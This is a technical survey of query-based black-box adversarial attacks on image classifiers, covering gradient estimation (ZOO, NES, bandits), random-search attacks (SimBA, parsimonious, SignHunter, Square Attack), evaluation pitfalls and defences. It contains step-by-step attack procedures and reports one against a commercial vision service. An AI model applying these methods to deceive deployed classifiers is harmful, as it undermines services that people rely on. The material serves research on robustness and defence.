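# Query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers and the semantic validity of adversarial images

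## What is a query-based black-box attack, and when does it count as a success?

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier names it wrongly, often without people noticing the change. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations, but their methods needed full access to the model. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker works without that access by sending the classifier an altered image, using the answer to choose the next alteration, and repeating this until the classifier makes a mistake or the attacker gives up. Each image sent, together with its answer, is a query. Cloud companies sell this kind of access to classifiers, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency,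 calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use.

### From pixel values to a label

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in total. Each value is between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The classifier turns these values into K scores, one for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way, as does most later work. In a neural network, a final step called the softmax usually turns the raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities. The predicted label changes at the decision boundary, which is the set of images where the two highest scores tie.

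### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send the model images and see its outputs. A black-box attack is score-based if those outputs include scores or probabilities, and decision-based if they include only the predicted label. Papers also call decision-based attacks hard-label or label-only.

White-box access is worth so much because of the gradient. For every one of the 150,528 values, the gradient gives the slope of some measure of error: how fast the error grows as that value goes up. Training a network uses slopes with respect to the model's parameters, and the attacker runs the same computation with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, then needs a single step:

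x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

Each value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever way increases the error. The step can have a large effect because many small changes add up. If the average slope is 0.0001 in absolute size and ε is 0.05, then changing all 150,528 values raises the error, to a first approximation, by 0.05 × 0.0001 × 150,528, or about 0.75. That is a large increase if the error is measured as a difference between two probabilities. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance from the original.

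A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to attack without it when scores are available. The first estimates the gradient from the scores of slightly altered copies of the image and uses that estimate in the descent step. The second uses no gradient and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help.

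Decision-based attacks see only the predicted label, so they learn much less from each query than score-based attacks do. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. Some decision-based attacks have narrowed this gap considerably.

### Goals and budgets

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a picture of a cat to be labelled "fire engine", the label "dog" does not count. Targeted attacks are much harder.

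Score-based attackers usually steer by the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest other score:

margin(x′) = score of the true class − highest score among all other classes

If the model gives a cat picture 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and less for every other class, the margin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. An alteration that changes the two scores to 0.41 and 0.44 makes the margin −0.03, and the model now classifies the picture as "dog". After each query, a score-based attacker can see how far the margin is from zero, while a decision-based attacker learns only whether it is above or below zero.

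The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and two norms commonly measure its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed in the chosen norm.

Changing all 150,528 values by 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of √(150,528 × 0.05²) ≈ 19.4. But a change with a similar L2 norm can have a much larger L-infinity norm. Turning a black patch of 11 by 11 pixels white changes 363 values by 1 each, which gives an L2 norm of √363 ≈ 19.1 and an L-infinity norm of 1, twenty times larger than before. An attacker can therefore concentrate the change in a few pixels under an L2 budget but has to spread it thinly across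 the image under an L-infinity budget.

The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for one image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives the usual formal test for a score-based attack. The attack starts from an image that the model classifies correctly. It succeeds if it finds an image within the perturbation budget whose margin is below zero, and it fails if the queries run out first. The label-only version in *GuidedRay* (2026) also fixes the target class, perturbation threshold and query budget before the attack begins, and it provides the attacker with at least one image that the model assigns to the target class.

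The success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies within both budgets. Papers often report the average number of queries alongside it. Both figures are needed to compare attacks because the average may cover only successful runs, as it does in Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison. Such an average excludes the difficult images on which an attack fails, so the attack can appear to need fewer queries than it does.

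### The condition that nobody checks

An adversarial image must meet two conditions: the model must misclassify it, and its true label, meaning the label people would give the modified image, must be the same as the original's. Pushing the margin for "cat" below zero is not enough, because an attacker could easily do that by painting over the cat and putting a dog in its place, and the model would then be correct to answer "dog".

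Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, wrote the second condition into the definition. Beside the classifier f₁ they place an oracle f₂, the decision process that produces the correct labels for the task. For photographs the oracle is often a group of human annotators. An image x′ is then an adversarial example for x if three things hold:

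- f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′): the classifier's label changes;
- d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂: the two images are close for the oracle;
- f₂(x) = f₂(x′): the oracle's label stays the same.

Here g₂ stands for the features that the oracle extracts from an image to classify it, d₂ for the distance between two sets of features, and δ₂ for a small constant. The middle line matters because people do not compare images pixel by pixel. For example, someone deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 0 can ignore the background pixels.

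Wang and colleagues then explain how earlier researchers could omit the third line. Those researchers assumed, mostly without saying so, that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that two images close together in the oracle's own features share a label with probability 1. Under that assumption, the third line follows from the second. But most of those papers also measured closeness with a norm on the raw input, which substitutes pixel distance for distance in the oracle's features. The claim that a change with a small norm preserves the label depends on both the continuity assumption and this substitution.

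Standard evaluations still assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Javeri and colleagues explain that attackers typically bound the perturbation's norm to avoid changing the correct label, and the success test in *Dashed Line Defense* has no separate check for this. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, says explicitly that evaluations start from correctly classified images and assume that x and x plus the perturbation have the same true label. This assumption can fail, because some perturbations within common budgets change what an image shows.

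The standard test compares the model's answer with the label of the starting image. It agrees with the oracle's test as long as the attack doesn't change the true label. The two can disagree if the model correctly classifies a handwritten 3 and an attack then alters the image until people read it as an 8. The standard test records a success if the model now answers "8", even though that answer is correct, and a failure if it still answers "3", which is now wrong.

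Starting from correctly classified images also prevents an evaluation from crediting the attack with mistakes that the model makes on unaltered images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify the next ordinary picture. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it.

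The main advantage of a norm bound is that it saves labour. The original image's label carries over, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without a person looking at any of them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm bound, in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. A picture would break a defence only if every human judge agreed on what it showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Because people had to look at each submission, the organisers planned to cap each team at ten attacks a day. A query-based attack can try thousands of candidate images for a single success, so human judges could realistically examine only the final ones.

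### Valid, imperceptible and natural-looking

An altered image is valid if its true label is the same as the original's. The alteration is imperceptible if people do not notice it. The image is natural-looking if a person who sees it without the original would take it for an ordinary picture. Papers often conflate these three properties, but one can easily hold without another.

Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a valid alteration that anyone can see. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic filter that looks for copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or put a large border around it. Viewers notice the change but don't care, because they can still watch the match.

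Hardly anyone would notice if a whole photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this perturbation is large in any of the usual norms, because nearly every pixel value has moved to a neighboring position. A norm bound can therefore exclude changes that people would miss. It can also allow changes that they would spot at once, since images at the same L2 distance from an original range from near-copies to obviously degraded images. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

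An altered image can look natural even when the change is easy to see. If the wall behind a person is repainted, the new picture looks ordinary on its own because walls come in many colours, but anyone who saw the two versions side by side would spot the difference immediately. A natural-looking image is also not necessarily a valid alteration of the original. For example, an ordinary photograph of a dog is not a valid alteration of a photograph of a cat.

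*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) makes these ideas measurable for unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel-norm limit. Its definition has three conditions. The label that most annotators choose must be the same before and after the attack. The model must give the altered image a different label. And people's average rating of how modified the altered images look must be within a set tolerance of their average rating for real images. The paper calls the third condition "imperceptibility", but raters judge each image on its own, so it is closer to "natural-looking" in the sense used here.

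### Comparing like with like

Attackers differ in more than whether they see scores or labels. Suya and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey along four dimensions. The table lists the settings for each dimension from least to most helpful to the attacker.

| Dimension | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive access | None; some | With none: a malware author who cannot query the victim's detector |
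| Feedback | Label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes | Label only: a face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "mismatch" |
| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the model's training data; partial; complete | Complete: a model trained on a known public dataset |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough | Too little: a handful of face photographs taken under the right conditions |

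Auxiliary data means whatever images the attacker has at the outset. Attackers with enough of them can train their own surrogate model, which helps them guess how the target behaves. Many attackers can download a trained model instead, and the survey treats such pretrained models as a separate sub-category. Much of the grid is empty. The survey found no attack built for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which is probably the usual position of a real attacker. It found only one attack designed explicitly for top-k scores, which many commercial services return.

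The survey warns about papers that compare a new attack with an older one that had fewer resources. Its main example is ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose promising directions and then estimates the gradient along them. In the original comparison, ODS-RGF beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way possible. They crafted adversarial images on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran Square Attack only where those images failed.

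| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying surrogate images | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs roughly half as many queries as Square Attack, but the last row shows that most of the benefit from the surrogate models did not come from the new method. The reduction in queries is therefore not sound evidence that the method is an advance.

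An attack that receives more information does not always do better. Suya and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries in which the model returned its top label and that label's confidence. Their adaptation of Square Attack to this setting clearly beat the earlier attack made for it, but a label-only attack that ignored the confidence figure outperformed both over most of the query range. As of 2023, nobody had found a good way to use the confidence figure, though it should help an attacker. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model returned, what the attacker already had, whether the attack was targeted, and whether the model had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial images to make a model resist them.

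## How does an attacker estimate a gradient from a model's scores?

A white-box attacker computes all the slopes of the gradient in one pass through the network. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate each slope by changing the image slightly, submitting it, and dividing the change in the score by the size of the change to the image. This approximate slope is called a finite difference. Each one takes one or two queries to measure, and an image has a great many slopes.

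### One pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slopes individually. For pixel value number i, they used

slope i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else, and h is 0.0001. Each slope takes two queries. Their largest target was Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so a full gradient costs 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query that is about three hours, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients.

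ZOO's f is a margin between logarithms of probabilities. Well-trained networks are often so confident that the attacker's progress is hard to see in the plain probabilities. In one test, the network classified a picture of a bagel as "bagel" with 97% probability and as the target class, "grand piano", with 0.0006%. Doubling the piano's probability barely changes the difference between the two probabilities, but it narrows the gap between their natural logarithms from about 12.0 to 11.3. ZOO also adds the squared L2 norm of the perturbation to the quantity it minimises, so it looks for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget.

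The attack estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 of the perturbation's values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values, and picks again. It also searches for a lower-resolution perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to full size by interpolation. That leaves 3,072 values to find, 87 times fewer than at full size. For difficult images the small grid may contain no solution, so the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 when progress stalls. On the larger grids it concentrates on regions where the perturbation has already changed most, which tend to lie around the main object.

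Using only the 32 by 32 grid, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images in untargeted attacks. Each attack could measure up to 192,000 slopes, which required 384,000 queries. This simple version failed on the bagel image, so Chen and colleagues chose it as a hard case for a targeted attack. With every refinement included, the network first classified the image as "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual enlargement of the grid.

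### All the pixel values at once

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient, changes every pixel value in every query. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied it to image classifiers. Let F(x) be a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target class. NES replaces it with its average over a cloud of noisy copies of the image:

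J(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

Here u holds one independent random number per pixel value, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the width of the cloud. Moving x moves the cloud, which makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. If π(θ|x) is the probability density of a copy θ = x + σu, then

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ|x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)]

because ∇π equals π times ∇log π. For a normal distribution, ∇log π(θ|x) is (θ − x)/σ², which is u/σ. Therefore

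∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u]

The right-hand side contains scores but no gradient of F, so an attacker can estimate it by sending noisy copies and averaging. The average converges very slowly in this form. If F(x) is about 0.5 and σ is 0.001, each term includes the random vector u multiplied by about 500, and this part carries no information about the slope. Using every direction together with its opposite removes it. With m pairs, the estimate becomes

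ĝ = (1/m) Σ { [F(x + σuₖ) − F(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ } uₖ

The fraction is now a finite difference along the direction uₖ. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out this equivalence in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the work. Each pair of queries measures how much of the true gradient lies along one random direction, and the estimate adds up the directions in proportion to those measurements.

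The attack then uses ĝ where a white-box attack would use the gradient. In each round it sends the noisy copies, computes ĝ, and takes a projected gradient step:

x ← clip(x + η · sign(ĝ))

The clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. The 2018 experiments used η = 0.01, σ = 0.001 and 50 noisy copies per step, made from 25 random directions and their opposites.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class for each and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each. The 2017 version reported the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of images need far more queries, and the attack could use up to a million on each.

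The NES papers report that their method needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. That is plausible for ImageNet, but nobody measured it under equal conditions. ZOO minimises an L2 norm and continues after its first success to shrink the perturbation, while the NES attack stops as soon as it succeeds within an L-infinity budget. The bagel's 3.9 million queries also come from a single image that the experimenters picked because it was difficult.

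### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixel values, the score is linear, and its true gradient is g = (3, −1, 0, 2). The attacker doesn't know g. The current score is 1, σ is 0.01, and the two random directions happen to be u₁ = (1, −1, 1, 1) and u₂ = (1, 1, −1, 1). (Real NES directions contain normally distributed numbers, but ones make the arithmetic easier.)

| Image sent | Score returned |
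|---|---|
| x + 0.01u₁ | 1.06 |
| x − 0.01u₁ | 0.94 |
| x + 0.01u₂ | 1.04 |
| x − 0.01u₂ | 0.96 |

The slope along u₁ is (1.06 − 0.94)/0.02 = 6, and the slope along u₂ is (1.04 − 0.96)/0.02 = 4. The estimate is

ĝ = ½ [6 · (1, −1, 1, 1) + 4 · (1, 1, −1, 1)] = (5, −1, 1, 5)

The estimate's length is wrong, but that hardly matters because the attack uses only signs. Agreement in direction is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 26/(√52 × √14) ≈ 0.96. The signs of the first, second and fourth values are correct, and the third has no effect on the score, so a step along sign(ĝ) raises the score exactly as much as a step along the true signs would. Measuring the four slopes one at a time with ZOO's formula would have taken eight queries instead of four.

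### Why random directions do worse in high dimension

According to *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021), the best possible gradient estimate from queries along a given set of directions is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. In the example, the projection onto the plane spanned by u₁ and u₂ contains 13/14 of the gradient's squared length, which is more than random directions usually capture. On average, k random directions in d dimensions capture k/d of the squared length, so two random directions in four dimensions would typically capture half, for a cosine of about 0.7 between the estimate and the true gradient.

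For Inception v3, 25 random directions capture on average 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, less than one ten-thousandth, and the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.01. The NES estimate is still right on average, but the error in any single estimate is typically about 100 times as long as the gradient. Matching the cosine of 0.96 in the four-pixel example would take around 249,000 directions, or 498,000 queries in opposite pairs, nearly as many as ZOO needs for the full gradient.

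A common variant compares every F(x + σu) with the same F(x). Each direction then takes one query instead of two, so the attacker can sample almost twice as many directions with the same query budget. But this variant keeps the error from curvature in the score, most of which opposite pairs cancel.

An estimate with a cosine of 0.01 is useful because an attack can add up small gains over hundreds of steps, so it does not need an accurate gradient. If all the slopes were equally steep, an estimate from 25 pairs would have about 50.4% of the signs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. A step using those signs raises the score a little. The NES attack also uses momentum, which averages out some of the noise by carrying part of each estimate into the next step.

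In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how accurate a gradient estimate must be for a one-step attack to work. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct gradient sign and the rest random signs. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. One step of 0.05 using these signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

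The number of queries needed also grows more slowly than the number of pixels. The 2017 version of the NES attack needed a mean of 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide and high, and 24,780 on ImageNet. The ImageNet images have 87 times as many values but needed only about five times as many queries. This may be partly because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change within the same L-infinity limit, though the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

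### What an attacker knows about the gradient in advance

*Prior Convictions* also compares NES with least squares, the standard method for estimating an unknown vector from a few measurements, to see whether a better formula could get more information from the same queries. It concludes that the two are practically equivalent and that neither can be improved upon. Its numerical bound on the difference for 100 queries exceeds the largest difference possible, so the bound alone does not establish this. The conclusion is still sound, because 100 random directions in 300,000 dimensions are so close to perpendicular that the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

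However, this optimality holds only if the gradient could be any vector. Ilyas and colleagues found two regularities that make real gradients partly predictable. Successive gradients during an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because each step changes the image so little. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. When they divided gradients into square tiles and replaced the slopes in each tile with their average, the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original.

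Their attack uses both facts. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient, and each update of the guess takes two queries:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two rival guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Move the image a short way along each rival guess and query both results.
3. Shift v towards the rival that raised the classifier's error more, in proportion to the difference.
4. Take a step with the image along the new v, and repeat from there without discarding v.

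Because the attack keeps v from one step to the next, it only has to correct an estimate that is already roughly right. It also uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing one number per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, which reduces the dimension d by a factor of about 36. The name "bandits" comes from a class of problems in which a player learns only the payoff of the move they make, as with a row of slot machines.

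The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image. NES needs far fewer queries here than in the targeted experiment because these attacks are untargeted.

| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | Bandits, successive gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
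| L-infinity | Bandits, both regularities | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| L2 | Bandits, successive gradients only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Bandits, both regularities | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

On the images where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack needed 2.5 times fewer queries under the L-infinity norm and 2.9 times fewer under L2. Averages over each attack's own successes understate this difference, because the NES averages leave out the difficult images on which it failed. But on another network, VGG16, with settings tuned for Inception v3, the full bandit attack failed more often than NES under the L2 norm (17.2% of images versus 11.6%).

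More recent work reduces the dimension with a generative model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six score-based attacks on the compressed representation inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generator then turned the altered representation back into a picture. With at most 720 queries per image, the one-query-per-direction variant of NES reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, reduced it only to 24.1%. These attacks are unrestricted, so their query counts are not comparable with those in the table.

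### When the estimate fails

A finite difference is useful only if a small change to the image moves the score measurably, and often it doesn't. If the true class's logit is 20 higher than any other, every competing class has a probability of about two in a billion or less. A service that rounds to six decimals then returns 1.000000 for both images in a pair, so the estimated slope is zero. Rounding the image has a similar effect. ZOO's step of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so if the attacker has to save the two images as ordinary 8-bit files, the files will be identical. A larger step avoids both problems but makes the estimate less accurate where the score curves.

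Gradient-based attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist close to the original but the gradients around it are too small or erratic to guide an attack to them. The model then appears more robust than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on a handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations. Under an L2 budget of 2.0, the model still classified 80.1% of images correctly against the bandit attack, 59.8% against projected gradient descent with exact gradients and 100 random restarts, and only 16.7% against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

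Gradient masking can hinder attacks that use exact gradients more than attacks that estimate them. On a digit model trained with a defence called clean logit pairing, a single run of projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 62.4%, while the bandit attack reduced it to 33.3%. This is likely because a finite difference compares values at points some distance apart, so it can detect a broad trend even where tiny irregularities distort the exact slope. With up to 10,000 restarts, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 4.1%, which suggests that the slopes were misleading around many starting points but not all.

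Dividing by 2σ magnifies any noise in the scores. In the four-pixel example, suppose each score can be wrong by 0.05. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by 0.1, and dividing by 0.02 turns this into an error of up to 5 in each slope. The measured slopes might be 1 and 9 instead of 6 and 4, which gives an estimate of (5, 4, −4, 5). Its cosine with the true gradient is 0.62 instead of 0.96, and the second value now has the wrong sign.

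A defender can add such noise on purpose. Javeri and colleagues added slight random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each incoming image and allowed attackers 1,000 queries. The success rate of the L-infinity bandit attack fell from 98.0% to 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.1% to 45.6% on an ImageNet classifier. Square Attack's success rate fell less, from 99.4% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. Attackers usually counter random noise by sending the same image repeatedly and averaging the scores, but halving the noise this way takes four times as many queries.

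Averaging does not remove errors that are the same every time. Gradient confusion, a defence proposed by Javeri and colleagues, returns altered probabilities that keep the top label but are chosen so that their slopes point away from the true gradient. It reduced the success rate of the L-infinity bandit attack on CIFAR-10 to 28.1%, and that of the L2 version from 82.7% to 0.9%. Honest customers also receive the distorted probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes across all classes added up to 0.58 on average, out of a maximum of 2.

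The reason the defence works so well is less clear. During a run of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by the altered scores differed from the true one by an average of only 25 to 28 degrees. Even at 28 degrees, the cosine with the gradient is 0.88, far higher than NES achieves in a single step. The angle alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop, and sudden jumps in the altered scores between neighbouring images may contribute.

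## Why do random changes often need fewer queries than an estimated gradient?

An attack that estimates a gradient spends most of its queries on measurement. NES, for example, sends 50 noisy copies of the image for each step, and these differ so little from the current image that they rarely fool the classifier themselves. Random search skips the measuring. The attacker chooses a loss, which is any number that should go down, such as the margin or the true class's probability, and repeats three steps:

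1. Propose a random change to the current image.
2. Query the changed image.
3. Keep the change if the loss has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Rastrigin introduced this method in 1963 as a general way to optimise a function. Every query tests a candidate adversarial image, and every success moves the image at once. If the loss is roughly linear around the current image, a proposal δ changes it by ⟨δ, g⟩, the sum of each pixel change times its slope in the gradient g. Since δ is as likely to point up the slope as down, and the rule keeps only the downward cases, the average fall in loss per query is

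½ E|⟨δ, g⟩|

The attacker can increase this quantity by proposing larger changes or changes that tend to line up with real gradients, and the main attacks do both.

### One direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presented SimBA, an attack that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. It draws its directions from an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. For each direction q, it adds 0.2q to the image and keeps the change if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting 0.2q, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it never uses q again. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

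In the simplest basis, each direction changes one colour of one pixel. SimBA-DCT instead uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. It starts with the one-eighth of patterns with the lowest frequencies, which are smooth, broad variations in brightness or colour. When Guo and colleagues tried random directions on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency patterns but only 73% of the single pixels.

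The directions are perpendicular, so the perturbation's L2 norm after T accepted steps is 0.2√T. For example, 625 accepted steps give a norm of 5. The table shows the results of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Bandits | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

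The comparison probably overstates SimBA's advantage. Guo and colleagues ran NES and bandits with their default settings and set no firm limit on SimBA's perturbation, which could have reached a norm of 20 in the 10,000 steps allowed. Andriushchenko and colleagues later counted SimBA-DCT as successful only if the norm stayed within 5. Under that limit, it failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50 and 35.5% on Inception v3, while bandits failed on 6.8% and 9.8%. SimBA can't undo a poor early step because every later direction is perpendicular to it, so progress stops once the norm reaches the limit.

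In targeted attacks, searching low frequencies reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 for SimBA to 4,854 for SimBA-DCT. However, SimBA-DCT still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, whereas SimBA succeeded on all of them. The low-frequency version had no advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10.

SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a list of labels with probabilities. Guo and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 photographs and succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline.

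### The corners of the cube

The perturbations allowed under an L-infinity budget of ε form a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and at its corners every value has changed by exactly ε. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, argued that an attacker need only search the corners. If the classifier's error is roughly linear within the cube, it is highest at the corner where each value has moved in the direction that increases the error. They also ran projected gradient descent to convergence on CIFAR-10 and found that most values in the resulting perturbations had changed by the full ε.

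This removes the question of how far to move each value, but n values still have 2ⁿ corners. The parsimonious attack searches them in blocks:

1. Divide the perturbation into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels for each colour, and set every block to −ε. A perturbation of 256 by 256 pixels has 192 such blocks.
2. Measure how much switching each block to +ε would raise the error, and switch the most useful blocks first.
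3. Switch blocks back to −ε where that raises the error.
4. Split every block into four and repeat.

To save queries, the attack stores each block's last measured gain and remeasures only the block with the largest stored gain. This shortcut is guaranteed to find the best block only if gains shrink as more blocks switch. Moon and colleagues show that gains can grow instead, with a two-pixel example in which switching the second pixel raises the error by 0.57 on its own but by 1.43 after the first pixel has switched. The shortcut still works well in practice.

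With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries on Inception v3, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with an average of 722 queries. Bandits succeeded on 94.9% with an average of 1,030 queries, and NES succeeded on 80.3% with an average of 1,660. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the parsimonious attack averaged 7,485 queries and NES averaged 16,284, and both succeeded on more than 99% of images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 48.0% of images, slightly more than the 47.2% that 20 steps of projected gradient descent achieved with exact gradients.

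*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies the parsimonious attack, SimBA and Square Attack as random search. Like the other two, the parsimonious attack tests whole changes, but it ranks them instead of drawing them at random.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, reached the corners of the allowed region by trying to recover only the signs of the gradient. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a guess at all the signs and moves every pixel value up or down by ε to match. It then flips all the signs, followed by the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, and undoes any flip that lowers the classifier's error.

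Suppose 1,000 slopes are equally steep and the first guess has the first 500 signs right and the rest wrong. An attacker can recover all 1,000 signs in three queries by testing the guess, flipping every sign, and then flipping the first half back. Flipping the signs one at a time would take 1,001 queries. Real gradients are less regular than this. With the gradient (3, −1, 0, 2) from the earlier four-pixel example and a guess of all pluses, no flip of more than one sign helps, and the complete search takes eight queries.

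If the error is close to linear, SignHunter can match the fast gradient sign method with about twice as many queries as the image has pixel values. For Inception v3, this would take more than 500,000 queries, but the attack usually succeeds long before it has recovered all the gradient signs. In a public CIFAR-10 challenge, SignHunter reduced the accuracy of a secret, adversarially trained network to 47.16% with at most 5,000 queries per image. The best earlier entry reduced it to 63.39%, but the earlier entries transferred images from other models without querying the target.

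SignHunter is weaker under an L2 budget because it always changes every pixel value by the same amount. With an L2 budget of 3 on a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit, it can change each pixel by only about 0.1, while other attacks may change ten pixels by 0.9 each.

### Square Attack

Square Attack also stays at the corners, but it changes one square region at a time and can put the square anywhere. Its L-infinity version works as follows:

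1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move red, green and blue up or down by ε, with a random sign for each colour.
2. Choose a random position for a square with the current side length.
3. Choose a random sign for each colour, and set the whole square to the original image plus or minus ε. Limit any value that would fall outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the result. Keep it if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the previous version.
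5. Stop if the margin is below zero or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2.

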